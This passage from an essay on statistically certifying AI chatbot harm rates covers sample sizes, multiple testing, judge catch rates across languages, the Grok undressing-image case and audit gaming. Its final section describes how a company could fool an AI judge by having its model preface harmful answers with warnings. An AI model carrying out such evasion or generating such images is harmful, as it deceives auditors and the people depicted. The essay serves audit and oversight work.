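Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts came from regenerated replies, which no user ever received. They also ran the same graders on replies that users did receive, and only those are deployed outputs. These are some of their rates for GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies:

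| Behaviour | Regenerated replies | Real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 24.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they can't support a certificate. A p-value accounts only for random sampling error, whereas most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the live product, and a larger simulation would have repeated them.

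The real replies are much closer to what an auditor needs. For GPT-5.4, the team sampled about 700,000 replies from the second and third weeks after release. The graders flagged hate in about 273 of them, a rate of 39.0 per 100,000, with a 95% upper bound of 43 per 100,000 under the pooled binomial test. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Certifying a rate below that would take about 600,000 outputs with none flagged, so a real sample of this size would be just large enough.

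These bounds apply to flagged replies in eligible conversations. To certify the harm rate, an auditor would also need a lower bound on the share of violations that the graders catch. The excluded conversations, including those of users who had not agreed to the use of their data, are effectively an unsampled stratum. A stratified test would also need traffic shares and counts for each market, but Williams and colleagues publish only aggregate rates. The certificate would expire quickly, because misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

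Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and a GPT-5 judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. If the judge flags none of a model's replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is 0.003%, but only for replies to WildChat's users. Most predictions from WildChat fell within a factor of 11 of the rate in ChatGPT, so a bound of 0.003% could correspond to 0.03% in ChatGPT. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agentic work, which is rare in WildChat.

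### Twenty limits at once

An auditor can certify that all 20 behaviours are below their limits by testing each at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests, if the certificate requires every test to pass. As with the splits of violations, if any behaviour is at or above its limit, a false certificate requires that behaviour's test to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tests can all use the same sample and don't have to be independent. However, requiring every test to pass makes a good system more likely to fail. If each test has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 20 pass only 12% of the time.

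The argument fails if the auditor runs 20 tests and then certifies whichever behaviours passed. If all 20 rates were exactly at their limits, one test would wrongly pass on average, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false certificate. Testing each behaviour at 0.25% instead of 5% keeps that chance to at most 5%, but for a limit of 0.1% it requires 5,989 clean outputs instead of 2,995.

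Williams and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they searched for new types of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the search would find any type with at least ten examples in the sample. Dividing the 5% error by ten gave a threshold of 0.00286%, and the search has at least a 95% chance of finding every new type that occurs at or above that rate. The claim that no such type exists is weaker and needs no correction, because it can be false only if the search missed some particular type. Without the correction, the same sample would support a threshold of about 0.0022%.

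Controlling the total through separate limits also takes many more clean outputs than testing it directly. If each of 20 behaviours has a limit of 0.005%, passing every test shows that fewer than 0.1% of outputs contain any of them, but this takes about 59,900 clean outputs. A single test that counts an output as a violation if it shows any of the 20 behaviours, with a limit of 0.1%, takes 2,995.

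### The Grok images

Outsiders can sample deployed outputs when a product publishes them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and identified 101 as likely showing children.

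The sampling error is small. The lower and upper one-sided 95% bounds are 64.4% and 65.5% for all sexualised images, and 0.43% and 0.60% for those that appear to show children. The second pair corresponds to about 19,600 and 27,500 images.

Labelling errors could be larger than the sampling error. An AI tool identified the sexualised images with an F1 score of 95%, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). If precision was perfect, recall could have been as low as 90%, and vice versa. The true share of sexualised images in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 72%, a range more than ten times as wide as the gap between the sampling bounds.

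Researchers checked the images of children by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. This removes most false alarms and makes the lower bound fairly secure. The upper bound is weaker because nobody knows how many such images the AI-assisted search missed, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. If the search found 80% of these images, the upper bound would rise from 0.60% to 0.74%.

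The estimated share also depends on which images are counted. The center counted images of men, women and children, including people in swimwear. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and estimated that they made up at least 41% of 4.4 million images posted over nine days. Neither figure is the share made without consent, which the center could not assess because it had not collected the prompts or original photographs.

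Both estimates leave out images made in Grok's app and on its website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a report by the Internet Watch Foundation that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. X later restricted what users could request from Grok's public account, but Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. An audit limited to public posts could therefore show a fall in the harm rate even if people were making the same images in the app instead. The audited period also matters. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before the surge, and a certificate for those days would have been little evidence of the harm rate over the next nine.

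### The cost of missed violations

Suppose reviewers catch a share c_s of the violations they see in stratum s and raise no false alarms. A sampled output is then a violation that they catch with probability c_sπ_s, so the chance that they report a clean sample is

(1 − c_sπ_s)^n_s ≈ e^(−n_s c_s π_s)

If all the violations are in stratum s, its rate is r/w_s, and the exponent becomes −r × n_s c_s/w_s. The worst split therefore puts the violations in the stratum with the smallest n_s c_s/w_s. With perfect labels, this is the smallest n_s/w_s, as before.

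A judge that is weak in one language can therefore determine the result for the whole chatbot. Suppose it catches 90% of violations in markets A, B and C but only 50% in D. The auditor draws 3,000 outputs in proportion to traffic, and the judge reports no violations. If the harm rate is at the 0.1% limit and all the violations are in D, the chance of this result is 22%, not 5%. A proportional sample needs 5,990 outputs to restore the 5% error rate, because the pooled test has to use half the original limit. With Fisher's function, the required sample rises from 7,750 outputs to 15,500.

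Oversampling the weak market is much cheaper. If the auditor makes n_s c_s/w_s equal in every market, the total number of clean outputs required is about

(3/r) × Σ w_s/c_s

For the chatbot, this comes to about 3,460 outputs, including 300 from D. The pooled test no longer applies because the sample isn't proportional, but Wendell and Schmee's test and multiplying the evidence with full bets both still apply. All of this requires the auditor to know c_s or a lower bound on it.

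False alarms are easier to correct than missed violations. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it will flag about 30 in a sample of 3,000 even if none of them are harmful. People can reread those 30 and clear them, but to find the violations the judge missed, they would have to reread everything it passed.

### Judges in different languages

The best evidence on how AI judges compare across languages comes from a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The testers gave two models prompts in ten languages and compared an AI judge's labels with those of human annotators. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four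 languages, including English, disagreement was 5% or less.

Disagreement rates don't give c_s, because they mix missed violations with false alarms. Annotators found about a fifth of all answers unacceptable. If that was also true in Mandarin, a disagreement rate of 10.6% could mean the judge caught from 47% to 100% of the violations. The lower end is a concern because the most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often passed. The figures are rough, since most languages had few annotators and each test ran only once.

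*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) is more encouraging. A majority vote of three judge models agreed with people on about 94% of answers, averaged across languages. Half of the 200 answers checked in each language were harmful, so even if every disagreement was a miss, the judges caught about 88% of the harmful ones on average, though the rate could be lower in a particular language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers across 12 South Asian languages. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, so it doesn't give c_s either. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports from initial experiments that the safety training of many models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in African languages with little training data.

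Judges can do far worse than any of these figures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied deployed customer-transaction agents, and its judge found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of the violations in any one market, the chatbot's auditor would need nearly 15,000 clean outputs in a proportional sample.

### Correcting the measured rate

The standard correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If the judge catches a share c of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, it flags a share p = cθ + f(1 − θ) of all outputs, where θ is the harm rate. Solving for θ gives

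θ = (p − f)/(c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating c and f from human-labelled outputs, and derives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both. The correction works best when violations are common. Suppose the judge flags 0.6% of the chatbot's outputs and c is 90%. The corrected harm rate is 0.11% if f is 0.5%, but 0.22% if f is 0.4% and zero if f is 0.6%. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 human labels.

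Small calibration sets can give impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when c − f is small. If the judge flags nothing, the formula doesn't help, because with f at zero it gives a harm rate of zero for any c.

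A certificate needs a lower bound on c_s instead. Suppose the chatbot's auditor reserves 1 percentage point of the 5% error rate for the risk of overestimating the judge's catch rate, or 0.25 points per market. If the judge catches all of 57 known violations from a market, the auditor can conclude with 99.75% confidence that it catches at least 90% of violations there. If this holds in all four markets, and the remaining 4 points cover sampling error, a proportional audit needs 3,575 clean outputs instead of 2,995.

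At a harm rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 57,000 outputs per market to find the 57 violations, far more than the audit itself requires. The auditor could instead use violations written by testers or collected elsewhere, but would then have to assume that the judge catches the same share of violations in the audited outputs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calls this the transport assumption and notes that a larger calibration sample doesn't remove the need for it.

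### Companies that know the judge

The transport assumption is hardest to defend when the company can adapt to the audit. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies platforms that recommend content and must keep a published harm score below a limit. The platform can choose among versions of the same content, such as different captions or paraphrases, and some versions score lower but are just as harmful.

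In one synthetic example, each kind of harmful content has an obvious version and a disguised one. With the limit at 0.10, a platform could pass while showing only harmful content. The proposed remedy gives every version of the same content the highest score that any of them receives. With the same limit, no platform could then pass if more than about 6% of what it showed was harmful, and the passing mix that best served the platform's interests contained no harmful content. In 500 random examples with a limit of 0.20, the remedy cut the average share of harmful content from 100% to 11.6%. All these scores were invented, so the results show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often platforms use it.

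Burnat and Davidson conclude that high average agreement between annotators doesn't bound the error in the audit, because the platform can shift exposure towards the few items on which annotators disagree. A chatbot company could do something similar with the warnings that misled the judge in the multilingual test. Suppose a judge misses harmful answers only when they open with a warning, and these make up 1% of the harmful answers in the calibration set, so the measured catch rate is 99%. If the company then trains its model to open every risky answer with a warning, the catch rate falls to zero while the harm rate stays the same.

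They accept two kinds of evidence in place of average agreement. The auditor can check every version individually, or can use an upper confidence limit to bound the error for each version and add that bound to the final bound on harm. Checking every version may be feasible for a fixed catalogue of posts, but not for ten million different chatbot answers. The error bound also has to be very small. If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 1%, ten times the chatbot's limit.

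The auditor can better account for answers that fool the judge by using a closed log. The auditor publishes the definition of harm, the judge and the limit in advance, waits until the month is over, and then has people check a random subsample of the outputs that the judge passed. By then the company has chosen what to show users. If it shifted traffic towards answers that fool the judge, those answers appear in the subsample in about the same proportion as among all the outputs the judge passed. The judge's average error is then the right quantity to measure, provided that the people checking recognise the violations and the auditor draws a new subsample for every audit.

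But this protection requires at least as much human reading as an audit without a judge. If people read 5,990 of the passed outputs and find no violations, then fewer than 0.05% of all passed outputs contain violations the judge missed, which leaves half the limit for the violations it caught. Finding no violations in 2,995 outputs drawn from all traffic would have certified the chatbot directly. The judge can still help a company pass by finding violations that people then confirm and count exactly, but it reduces the reading only if the auditor trusts its catch rate. At a limit of 0.001%, the auditor must either have people read about 300,000 outputs or rely on a catch rate that the company may have learned to lower.
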